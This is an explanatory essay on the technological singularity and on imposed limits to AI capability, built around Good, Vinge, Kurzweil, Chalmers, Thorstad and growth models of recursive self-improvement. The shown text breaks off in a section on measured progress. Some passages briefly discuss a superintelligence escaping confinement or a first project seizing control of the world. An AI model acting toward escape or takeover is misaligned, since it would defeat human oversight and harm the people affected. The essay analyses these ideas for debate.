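# The technological singularity and whether there should be limits on what AI may achieve

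## What "the singularity" means and what a limit on AI would be

The technological singularity is a hypothetical break in human history that would occur if machines took over designing better machines and, within a short time, far surpassed human intelligence. This rapid and sustained rise in machine capability, driven by AI systems that do AI research, is called an intelligence explosion. It would produce a superintelligence, a system that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. If such a system is possible, people may have to decide whether anyone should be free to build it. A limit on AI, in the sense used here, is one answer to that question.

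### Where the word comes from

The mathematician John von Neumann is usually credited with first applying the word "singularity" to human history, based on one sentence in an obituary. Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann*, recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form. Later writers often present this as von Neumann's own statement, but it is Ulam's summary of the conversation, and it is unclear who chose the word. The sentence is about technology in general and does not mention intelligent machines.

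The idea that machines would surpass people has a separate history. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), in a timeline of early ideas, records that in 1951 Alan Turing expected thinking machines to "outstrip our feeble powers" before long and at some stage to take control. The statistician I. J. Good sketched a mechanism for this in 1959 and gave it its standard form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). That paper defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention humans need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to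 tell us how to keep it under control".

Good's paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, and he thought it more likely than not that one would exist before the end of the twentieth century. He presented docility as a condition for benefiting from the machine, not for building it.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, applied von Neumann's word to Good's idea. By his own account, reproduced in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he first spoke of a "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. He put the idea into print in *Omni* magazine in January 1983, writing that once people create intelligences greater than their own, history reaches a transition as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. He presented this partly as a problem for novelists, who now needed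 a nuclear war in any story set more than a century ahead, to hold progress back enough for the world to stay intelligible.

Ten years later, Vinge (1993) made the case at length in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, written for a NASA symposium. The paper listed four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", large computer networks that "wake up" together with their users, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He differed from von Neumann in treating superhuman intelligence as the essence of the singularity. Without it, he thought, the world would get only a glut of technical riches that nobody properly absorbed.

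The best-known version, Ray Kurzweil's, is again about technology in general. *The Six Epochs*, the first chapter of Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), defines the singularity as a future period in which technological change is so fast and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. Kurzweil estimated that the rate of fundamental innovation doubles every decade. Ten doublings multiply a rate by 1,024, which is how he arrived at some twenty thousand years of progress in the twenty-first century, measured at the pace of the year 2000. He expected people to merge with their machines rather than fall behind them. He also opened a section with Good's famous passage but ended the quotation just before the words about docility.

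Kurzweil was careful about the mathematics. In mathematics a singularity is a point at which a quantity grows past every finite bound, as y = 1/x does when x shrinks towards zero. If the quantity is a level of technology and x is the time left until some date, the curve goes to infinity on that date. Kurzweil's own curves do nothing of the kind. An exponential has a finite value at every moment, and he granted that the growth rates would "remain finite, although extraordinarily large". The rupture is in how things would look to people without enhanced brains. (Whether machine intelligence could follow a steeper curve, one with a true singularity in it, depends on the growth model.)

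Kurzweil dated the singularity to 2045, largely by extrapolating computing power. The 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* finds obvious weaknesses in treating intelligence as processing power, but notes that processing power has grown faster since about 2010 than he predicted.

### Three senses of the word

The word now has several meanings, and people who argue about "the singularity" are often arguing about different things. Yudkowsky (2007), an AI theorist and founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sorted these meanings into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong one.

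Kurzweil's school, accelerating change, holds that most people underestimate how much change they will see in their lifetimes. They expect roughly as much as in the recent past, but advances in technology speed up further advances. In the strong version, the acceleration follows a smooth curve, typically an exponential, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when a given technology will arrive.

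Vinge's "event horizon" school is named after the boundary of a black hole, from behind which no light escapes. Humans have been the most intelligent beings on the planet for a hundred thousand years and have produced all of its technology, so a world with more intelligent beings would differ in kind from one changed only by new gadgets. The strong claim is that nobody can predict such a world at all, because one would have to be as intelligent as a superior mind to know what it will do. Yudkowsky illustrated this with IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue, whose moves can be predicted only by someone who plays at its level. The example also shows a limit of this claim, since a weak player who cannot foresee Deep Blue's moves can still predict with some confidence who will win.

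The third sense, the intelligence explosion, centers on Good's feedback loop. Intelligence produces technology, and if that technology produces greater intelligence, the process feeds itself. Yudkowsky, who counted himself in this camp, compared the strong form of the claim to a nuclear chain reaction. In that form, each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size, and the process reaches superintelligence before it meets any physical limit.

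Yudkowsky observed that the core claims support one another but the strong claims conflict. Suppose a forecaster extends today's trend in computer hardware to 2099, past the arrival of superhuman AI. The forecaster assumes that the world will still be predictable after that arrival, which Vinge's school denies, and that progress will keep its old pace once faster minds do the research, which Good's school denies.

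The intelligence explosion matters most to the question of limits because it has a particular cause, machines that do the research behind better machines, and people could decline to set that cause in motion. They may have to agree on a limit beforehand, since one agreed after this process outpaces parliaments and regulators may come too late. Accelerating change is spread over every branch of technology, so there is no one thing to stop. If its curves are as smooth as its advocates believe, governments can also watch a threshold approach and legislate when it is near. The event horizon is a claim about the limits of human knowledge, which gives people a reason for caution. But in its strong form it weakens the case for a limit on AI as much as the case against one, because a person who can predict nothing about the world after superintelligence cannot predict that it will be bad.

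Even if superintelligence arrived slowly, over a century of ordinary engineering, people would have to decide whether to allow it. Someone who rejects the idea of an intelligence explosion can therefore consistently favour a limit on AI, but would not have the prospect of an explosion as a reason to act quickly.

### Superintelligence and recursive self-improvement

Two of these terms need careful definition because a limit would have to refer to them. A chess program that beats every human is not a superintelligence, because it only plays chess. Good's definition requires a machine to surpass humans in all intellectual activities. Requiring it to surpass them in nearly all is more practical, since a machine that lagged in some minor skill could still transform everything else.

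Definitions also differ over whom the machine must exceed. Good compared it with any single person. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) set a much higher standard, describing an explosion that ends in systems far more capable than "biological humanity as a whole". A machine that outdid each living physicist might still fall short of all of them together, with their laboratories and a century of accumulated results. A ban that used Good's threshold would therefore take effect well before one that used Muehlhauser and Salamon's.

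Vinge also distinguished speed from quality. He called a mind weakly superhuman if it was like a human mind but ran very fast. A strongly superhuman mind would be different in kind, and better. To illustrate the difference, he asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach any human insight in a thousand years of a dog's life. He thought most speculation assumed the weak kind, but that the strong kind was the better guide to what might follow.

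All of this assumes that minds can be ranked on a single scale. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, objected that Kurzweil and the philosopher Nick Bostrom seem to treat intelligence as one-dimensional, and that neither discusses intelligence at any length. The objection does not rule out superintelligence, since a machine could exceed humans on every dimension. But it complicates the idea of a limit as a single ceiling. If capability has many dimensions, anyone proposing a limit has to specify which ones it covers, such as skill at AI research, persuasion or designing pathogens.

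Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces more capable AI, which then does that research better. This loop can run through an entire industry as well as within a single program that rewrites its own code. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes loops in AI software, chip technology and chip production. The software loop is the fastest because its delay is the time needed to train a new model, while the production loop is the slowest because it requires building factories. AI could take over the software work well before chip production, so self-improvement may be under way in software while people still do most of the work of making chips.

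### Two questions about upper limits

The phrase "upper limits of AI" covers a question of fact, how capable AI can become, and a question of policy, how capable people should allow it to become. The answer to the factual question depends on whether there is a natural ceiling, a level that physics, data or method prevents AI from passing. The answer to the policy question would be an imposed limit, which people choose to set regardless of what is technically possible.

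Vinge described one possible natural limit on AI. Some researchers at a 1992 workshop suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most of their colleagues believed, so the hardware of the day might have been ten orders of magnitude short of a human brain. If they were right, Vinge wrote, engineers would fail to automate increasingly complex chip design, and hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s. The world would have some very powerful computers, but none that ever "woke up". The growth in computing power since 2010 counts against that forecast, though other limits remain conceivable.

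The best-known official-sounding text on the subject is the Capability Caution Principle, one of the 23 Asilomar AI Principles that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published in 2017. Under the principle, since there is no consensus, "we should avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities". This is advice about forecasting what AI could do, so someone who accepts it can still want strict limits on AI or none at all.

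The principle is also weaker than some of its supporters have made it. Conn (2017), in *How Smart Can AI Get?*, interviewed researchers about it for the institute and described it as the view that, until evidence arrives, it is safer to assume no upper limits at all. Assuming there is no limit is a stronger position than declining to assume one. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, gave the best defence of the stronger reading, arguing that cryptographers plan for the worst case by default and that people who prepare for a maximally capable AI lose little if it never comes. That is a sound rule for safety planning, but it is no reason to believe that AI will be maximally capable. Dan Weld of the University of Washington accepted the principle as a scientist but disliked what he took to be its suggestion that superhuman AI was close.

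Guruduth Banavar, then a vice president at IBM Research, moved within a sentence from whether machine intelligence has a natural limit to whether people should impose one. He agreed that nobody should take a natural limit for granted, and his reason was that he did not want "artificial limits" placed on AI's progress. But not wanting an imposed limit is not evidence about whether a natural one exists. The reverse mistake, treating the absence of a known natural limit as a reason not to impose one, does as much harm, because a law against superintelligence could matter only if no natural limit stops AI first.

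Vinge thought an imposed limit on AI would not hold. He argued that every advance in automation brings such a large military, economic and even artistic advantage that a law against it merely ensures that someone else gets there first. If he is right, a limit would fail in practice, though it might still have been desirable.

### "Never" and "not until"

An imposed limit on AI can be principled or conditional. A principled limit rests on a reason that would still hold if safety engineering improved or costs changed. A conditional limit ends once stated conditions are met, such as proof of safety or public consent.

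Two people could have different reasons for opposing a proposal to build a superintelligence and have it run a country's economy. One thinks it should never be built, because people ought to govern themselves, however well a machine might do it for them. The other thinks it should not be built until it is shown to be safe. For now, both would vote against the proposal. If engineers produced a proof of safety that every expert accepted, the second person would have no further objection, but the first would still be opposed because their objection was never about safety.

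The wording of a demand doesn't always show whether the limit is conditional or unconditional. Vinge held that confining a superhuman machine was "intrinsically impractical". Someone who agreed, and who feared what an unconfined machine would do, might well call for a permanent ban. That limit would still be conditional, because a method of confinement that worked would remove the reason for it. Similarly, a demand for proof of safety can amount to a permanent ban in practice if no one can meet the standard of proof. To tell the two kinds apart, one has to ask whether the advocate would still want the limit if safety were proved.

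Defenders of a conditional limit need evidence about risk, and they must specify what test would end the limit and who would apply it. Defenders of a principled limit can concede every point about engineering, but they must explain what would be wrong with a machine that harmed nobody.

### The dispute in late 2026

Several leaders of AI companies now speak of the singularity in the present tense. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in July 2026 that the world was in it, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund in October that it had begun that year. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said humanity was "in the foothills of the singularity". Altman also described the transition as one exponential curve with no decisive tipping point. This is accelerating change in Kurzweil's sense, a weaker claim than saying that a chain reaction has started.

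Philosophers remain divided about the singularity. Some earlier writers tried to close the discussion by calling the singularity a myth, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it has moved into the mainstream, and avoiding human extinction has become a common theme in the major AI companies. The opposing positions on extinction risk seem to have hardened, according to the encyclopedia.

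The debate over imposed limits now extends to bills and open letters, and there is some evidence of what the American public would accept. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such rules, reported in October 2025 that three-quarters of US adults wanted strong regulation of AI development, preferring oversight like that of pharmaceuticals to self-regulation by the industry. Drug regulation is a conditional limit, because a company may not sell a new medicine until trials have shown that it is safe and effective.

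## The argument that machine intelligence could run away

I. J. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could outdo people at designing machines. He assumed that each machine would improve on its designer by enough, and soon enough, to keep the process going. Philosophers have since split his argument into premises that critics can challenge separately, and economists and mathematicians have modeled the process with growth equations. A few numbers in these equations determine whether growth in intelligence peters out, stays steady or runs away.

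### Chalmers's premises

The standard version of the argument is by the philosopher David Chalmers. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set a high bar for superintelligence: a machine as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. In plain words, the argument runs:

1. Human-level AI will exist before long.
2. If human-level AI exists, AI more intelligent than any human will exist soon after.
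3. If AI more intelligent than any human exists, superintelligence will exist soon after.
4. So superintelligence will exist before too long.

Each line of Chalmers's argument includes the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the argument makes much weaker claims about timing than Vinge's or Kurzweil's. Chalmers wrote that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat over one half.

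For the first premise to hold, human intelligence must come from something that engineers can copy or match. Chalmers argued that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to simulate closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. He also argued that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. He measured intelligence by behaviour alone, which sets aside the objection that a simulated brain might lack consciousness or real understanding. The evolutionary argument is the weaker of the two. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out that intelligence may be an extremely rare accident, and that our existence doesn't show otherwise, since any beings who ask the question must live where the accident happened. For this reason, Chalmers gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role in *The Singularity: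 A Reply*, his 2012 answer to 26 commentaries.

The second premise requires an extendible method, meaning a way of making intelligent systems that people can easily improve to make more intelligent ones. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but it does not qualify because doing it better does not produce geniuses. Brain simulation does not qualify either, because a more exact simulation is no cleverer than the brain it copies. Machine learning does seem to qualify, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or extend the training. Rejecting the premise would mean holding that humans are already at a limit, either of intelligence itself or of what they can build. Chalmers saw little reason to believe that evolution happened to stop at such a limit.

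The third premise is Good's idea, and it needs the most support. It depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If so, a machine that is more intelligent than its creator by some margin can design a successor that is better by at least the same margin, the successor can do the same, and intelligence increases without limit. If each generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the last, the forty-ninth is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the system that began the series. But if the gains halve each time, to 5 percent, then 2.5 percent and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21 percent.

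The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of shrinking steps can approach a limit. Chalmers answered that his definitions require a minimum step at every generation, so McDermott's objection was to the proportionality thesis. He granted that the argument may depend largely on that thesis and was mildly disappointed that no commentator had examined it.

A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences used a parallel argument to show why the thesis needs its own support. A superteacher is someone whom we teach to surpass all existing teachers. Teaching teachers is a form of teaching, so a superteacher could produce still better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Hardly anyone expects this, because a teacher who is 10 percent better does not reliably produce pupils who teach 10 percent better, and the pupils' brains limit how far they can improve. Good's argument has the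 same form, so its defenders have to show that designing AI differs from teaching in the relevant way.

Chalmers also restated the argument without the disputed notion of general intelligence. This version requires only that a specific ability, such as programming, grows along with the ability to create better programmers. Other abilities would explode only if they grew with that one, so an explosion in programming skill need not bring equal gains in medicine, warfare or wisdom.

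Some defeaters are circumstances, such as a war or an energy shortage, and others are motives, such as a decision to prevent the research. An imposed limit on AI is therefore a defeater, and Chalmers's conclusion leaves open whether people will impose one. He thought motives were the most likely obstacle, but he doubted that prevention could succeed indefinitely. When he discussed prevention with cadets and staff at the US military academy at West Point, they agreed that the government would not try it, because a foreign power would then be more likely to develop the technology first.

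### Growth below, at and above the threshold

None of these premises gives a speed. Most mathematical models of the loop start from one equation, which Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, takes as the standard approach:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A measures AI capability, dA/dt is its rate of growth, and k is a constant that sets the pace. The exponent r describes how much present capability helps further progress. When r is 1, doubling A doubles the rate of progress, so A grows exponentially, doubling at equal intervals. When r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before. If r is one half, A grows with the square of time, and if r is zero, it grows in a straight line.

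When r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the intervals shrink so fast that infinitely many of them fit into a finite period. If A₀ is the starting level, A goes to infinity at the time

t* = A₀^(1−r) / (k(r − 1))

If r = 2 and both k and A₀ equal 1, the solution is A = 1/(1 − t), a hyperbola. Capability doubles by t = 1/2, again by t = 3/4 and again by t = 7/8, and it passes every finite level before t = 1, which makes this a singularity in the mathematical sense. Chalmers's proportionality thesis alone does not imply such a singularity, because equal percentage gains in generations of equal length give only r = 1.

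Hardly anyone who uses the equation thinks that a real quantity would become infinite. Ord takes the date as a sign that something the model leaves out must take over earlier. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) recalls a well-known precedent. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population and found that the curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth began to slow within a couple of decades of the forecast.

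The equation also shows that Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that even machines that do all AI research by themselves will not set off an explosion if r is below 1. The paper reserves "intelligence explosion" for capability that goes to infinity in finite time, although the usual sense of the term does not require infinity. It calls the weaker condition, in which growth speeds up without any added human labour or computing power, "self-sustaining acceleration".

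### What decides the exponent

The exponent need not be a guess. Economists derive it from a model of research that Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain why ever larger numbers of researchers had not made economies grow ever faster:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

In this equation, A is the level of technology, L is the amount of research labour and δ is the productivity of a researcher. The parameter λ measures how much progress increases when more people do research at the same time. If λ were 1, twice the staff would make twice the progress. Jones expected λ to be below 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work, which economists call the stepping-on-toes effect. The parameter β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the easy ones run out, which is the fishing-out effect. With a fixed staff and β above zero, the growth rate falls as technology advances.

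Automation changes the model because the technology now supplies the labour. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and C the computing power available for research. The amount of AI labour is then L = CA, since software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many researchers on the same chips. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If C is constant, this is the earlier equation with r = 1 + λ − β. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the research staff, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, but the remaining ideas are harder to find, which divides it by 2^β. Growth therefore runs away when λ is greater than β, even though ideas keep getting harder to find.

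Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue from empirical evidence that it could. Purely for illustration, Li and colleagues take the central estimates from an earlier study, 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. They use r for the ratio λ/β instead, which crosses 1 at the same point. These estimates give an r of 1.39, well into the explosive range. But a λ of 1.40 means that researchers help one another more than they get in one another's way, which Jones's model rules out. With λ at 1 and the same β, r would be 0.99 and progress would slow down.

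In this derivation, A stands for efficiency, so the model describes a fast-growing supply of AI researchers who are no more intelligent than before. Ord calls this a labour explosion. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because the AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent, but nobody has yet modelled that effect well.

### Thorstad's five reasons for doubt

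The philosopher David Thorstad makes the most sustained case against these growth assumptions in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent notion and that machines may come near the human level. But he doubts that their intelligence would then accelerate through several orders of magnitude, as the hypothesis requires.

Thorstad begins with the principle that extraordinary claims need extraordinary support. In Bostrom's model in *Superintelligence* (2014), for example, machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad argues that showing such growth is possible, or that a few considerations point towards it, is not enough. This is a strong objection to Bostrom's numbers, but a much weaker one to a forecast that a few years of progress will happen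 in one.

His next reason is that good ideas become harder to find. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s. Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip about every two years, continued from 1971 to 2014 only because chip makers kept adding money and staff while research productivity fell eighteenfold. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same difficulty, because it lies in the problem itself. He is right, but Jones's model already includes this effect as β. The examples show that β is above zero, but the loop stalls only if β is at least as large as λ.

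The third reason is bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest doesn't speed up, the whole process runs only ten times faster. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models this objection. Jones's equation treats labour as a single quantity, which implies that some number of first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and splits research into many tasks that cannot substitute for one another. In this model, AI has to improve both the share of tasks it can do and the work it gets from each unit of computing power.

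An intelligence explosion requires AI to become more efficient and to learn new tasks, both fast enough, and rapid progress in one cannot make up for a lack of progress in the other. If AI only becomes more efficient, the tasks left to humans limit overall progress. If it only learns new tasks, a fixed stock of chips has to be spread over more and more of them. Runaway growth occurred in 49 percent of Tadepalli's simulations, so bottlenecks do not settle the question in Thorstad's favour.

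Fourth, there are physical constraints. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and each new factory costs billions of dollars. Such limits eventually end every growth process, and how soon they would end the growth of machine intelligence depends on where the natural ceilings are.

Thorstad's last reason is that intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than the resources behind it. The best chips had about 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling, exponential increases in computing power brought roughly linear gains in performance.

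This reason depends on the choice of scale. Ord explains that a chess player's Elo rating is a logarithm of playing strength. A steady rise in Elo is an exponential rise in the odds of beating a given opponent, so the same record can count as linear or exponential progress. Thorstad invited his opponents to supply a measure of performance that grows exponentially. One candidate now comes from the evaluation group METR, which measures the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate. Tadepalli reports that this length has doubled every four to seven months. This meets the challenge as Thorstad put it, but it does not show that a system that can complete tasks twice as long is twice as good at designing AI.

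### His case against Chalmers and Bostrom

Chalmers had supported the proportionality thesis with one comparison between Alan Turing and an average person. He argued that the difference in their talent for design was relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designs nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one data point from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were still available, so it cannot show that the returns stay high through dozens of rounds. The comparison also substitutes skill at design for intelligence. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and still unable to do his work. Both objections seem right, and they leave the thesis without much support from Chalmers, though they do not show that it is false.

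In Bostrom's model, a system's rate of improvement equals the design effort applied to it divided by its "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. If the system does its own design work, effort rises in proportion to its intelligence. If recalcitrance is also constant, r = 1 and growth is exponential. Bostrom gets hyperbolic growth by assuming that recalcitrance is inversely proportional to intelligence, which makes r = 2.

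Bostrom's reason for this was that computer systems had doubled in capacity about every eighteen months under roughly constant effort. Thorstad answers that the effort was far from constant, given the eighteenfold fall in research productivity, and that capacity is not intelligence. The record instead suggests that recalcitrance has been rising. Bostrom also described ways progress might speed up, such as training on more text or moving to better hardware. Thorstad finds several of these plausible as ordinary improvements but sees nothing in them to suggest an explosion. His criticism of the historical argument is convincing, and a defender of r = 2 would now need different evidence.

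### The reply from growth economics

Standard models of economic growth predict runaway growth even under diminishing returns, if AI can replace human workers. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) models output as depending on technology and capital, where capital includes machines that do the work of people. An economy can then use its output to build more workers, which it can't do with humans. Growth is hyperbolic if the exponent on capital plus the ratio of λ to the fishing-out parameter exceeds 1. The best estimate of that ratio for the US economy is about 0.32, which means ideas there get harder to find quite quickly, but growth is still hyperbolic for any capital exponent above 0.68. If doubling all the machines and AI workers doubled output, the exponent would be 1, well above that threshold.

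The result depends on reinvestment. In a feedback loop that involves only software, with a fixed stock of chips, nothing is added to the 0.32, and progress slows down because λ is only a third of β. Erdil and Besiroglu's argument therefore supports a broad explosion that involves factories and power stations. It supports a sudden explosion inside a single laboratory only if software research has much better returns than research in general.

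Thorstad can accept this mathematics, because he treats diminishing returns as one of several grounds for doubt, not as proof that an explosion is impossible. He argues that advocates must give strong reasons for their growth assumptions, and a model that yields hyperbolic growth with suitable exponents is not evidence that the exponents are suitable. He also separates the singularity hypothesis from weaker claims about the economy, which he considers contentious but worth taking seriously. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, defining explosive growth as output rising more than 30 percent in a year. An economy could grow that fast without containing anything that surpasses humans as far as humans surpass mice.

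Thorstad has the better argument about the burden of proof, at least against the strongest forms of the hypothesis. But low confidence in an explosion is different from confidence that none will come, and researchers can try to measure the exponents. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the loop is still too weak to sustain itself, though it is getting stronger.

### Why generation time matters

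All these models treat the feedback as continuous, as if each small gain immediately helped produce the next. Real improvements come in rounds, because someone has to design a new model, train it and put it to use before it can help with the next one. Ord compares this to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If the two are thirty metres apart, the howl gets louder in steps of about a tenth of a second. Those steps are too short to notice, but in AI research they can last for months.

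Whether A can reach infinity in a finite time depends on how long each round takes, which Ord calls the generation time. Suppose each round takes a year and adds A² to A. The continuous version of this rule is the hyperbola with r = 2, which reaches infinity in a finite time. With yearly rounds, starting from 1, A goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442. This is much faster than any exponential, but A is finite in every year because only finitely many rounds have taken place and each has added a finite amount. A also stays finite under any other rule, however steep, as long as the rounds cannot become shorter than some fixed length.

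Ord's singularity theorem states exactly when A can still reach infinity in finite time. Two conditions must both hold:

- The generation times must shrink so fast that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total. Ord names this the Zeno condition, after the ancient paradoxes about infinitely many steps.
- The gains, added together, must grow without bound.

The Zeno condition requires the rounds to take a finite total time, which is not guaranteed even if their lengths shrink towards zero. Rounds of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on add up to one year, but the sum of rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on grows without limit.

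The condition on the gains is surprisingly weak. A singularity depends far more on how quickly the rounds shorten than on how much each achieves. Suppose the nth round takes 1/n of a year and multiplies A by 2^A, so that A soon becomes too large to write in ordinary notation. There is still no singularity, because the rounds do not shorten fast enough for their total time to be finite. Now suppose the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 of a year and adds only 1/n to A. The total time is finite, about a century, and A reaches infinity within it.

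Li and colleagues proved a matching result for continuous models, in which any fixed delay between an improvement and its effect on research, however short, prevents the blow-up. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also models delayed feedback, and the delay again becomes the limiting factor as research speeds up.

Generation time seems very likely to have a minimum. According to Ord, the feedback loops that could drive AI progress take decades for a successor to the machines that print today's chips, months for better training methods, and seconds for changes to the software around a model. The fastest loops improve only a small part of what makes a better AI researcher, so on their own they would soon run out of improvements. Ord thinks growth could plausibly be exponential at the pace of human research, then accelerate as automation shortens generation time, settle into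 a much faster exponential once generation time reaches its minimum, and finally level off.

If the gains per round grow more than proportionally with capability, the default is growth that is faster than exponential but has no singularity. λ and β were meant to settle whether the gains do grow that way, and Ord's theorem leaves that question open. The theorem does show that a short run of data cannot settle it either. Capability that grew by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third might look like the start of a hyperbola, but if that pattern continued, A would never become infinite. This supports Thorstad's complaint about arguments from a single point on the curve, and it counts equally against taking a slow year as proof that no explosion is coming.

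### Solomonoff's example

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, published a simple model in 1985 in which both of Ord's conditions hold. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years because of the work of human engineers, and AI systems then take over that work. After the first doubling the AI engineers run twice as fast, so the second takes one year. The third takes six months, the fourth three months, and the total is

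2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

Infinitely many doublings occur before the end of year 4. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and notes that it is logically independent of an intelligence explosion, because it does not require the engineers to become more intelligent.

Now suppose that no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because it takes that long to make and test a new chip. The first four doublings are unaffected and end after three years and nine months. After that there are four doublings a year, so there is no singularity in year 4 or any later year. But by the end of year 8 there have been 21 doublings, and computing speed has risen about two millionfold (2^21), compared with four doublings and a sixteenfold rise at the old human pace.

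The size of the outcome depends heavily on the floor:

| Shortest possible doubling | Doublings by the end of year 8 | Rise in computing speed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years (no feedback) | 4 | 16 times |
| 1 year | 7 | 128 times |
| 6 months | 12 | 4,096 times |
| 3 months | 21 | about 2 million times |
| 1 month | 54 | about 18 quadrillion times |
| none | infinitely many by year 4 | infinite |

The example favours an intelligence explosion because it ignores physical limits and assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work, whereas each doubling under Moore's law has needed more labour and capital than the last. Under these assumptions, the floor that rules out a singularity still allows an enormous rise.

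### How much explosion the debate about limits requires

The case for deciding on limits early requires only that AI advance faster than institutions can respond. A modest speed-up would be enough for that, even without a singularity in the mathematical sense. Ord gives the example of a feedback loop that makes research ten times faster but doesn't change the shape of the curve. Each year would then bring a decade of progress, and a law that took two years to pass would arrive twenty years of progress late. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) argue that a software explosion would probably be finite and of about this size. They estimate a chance of about 60 percent that it would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about 20 percent that it would compress more than ten years into the same period.

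Some arguments for limiting AI depend on rapid growth in its intelligence. Bostrom expected superintelligence to emerge within minutes or days, or at most within months or a few years, and inferred that the first project to build it could gain control of the world before anyone else caught up. If growth is slower, rivals and governments have time to react. Thorstad concludes that those who fear a catastrophe without a singularity have to explain how AI systems would come to dominate, how they could do so with less than godlike abilities, and why prevention cannot be left to later generations who will know more. The speed of growth does not determine whether a superintelligence would be benevolent.

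Speed determines how long people have to carry out the tests that would lift a conditional limit, though the case for a principled limit does not depend on speed. The generation time is therefore worth watching, and Ord suggests that governments require the leading AI companies to report theirs, especially for the main stages of training.

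## How fast AI is improving itself, and what could stop it

The growth models don't determine how strong the feedback loop is, so it has to be measured. In November 2026, OpenAI published a record of how well its models predict text, and the evaluation group METR reported figures from an investigation at Anthropic. Both sets of figures show progress speeding up, but they don't show AI doing the research by itself, and how much of the speed-up comes from AI is disputed.

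### OpenAI's loss record

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict text one short piece (a token) at a time. Its loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed that AI developers compare their models by loss. Pachocki published OpenAI's own figures, even though they show competitors more clearly where the company stands.

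The figures are log-perplexities. Perplexity expresses a model's uncertainty about each token as a number of equally likely options. Assuming natural logarithms, the usual convention, GPT-3.5's score of 0.99 corresponds to about 2.7 options, GPT-4's 0.91 to about 2.5, and a score of 0.76 to about 2.1.

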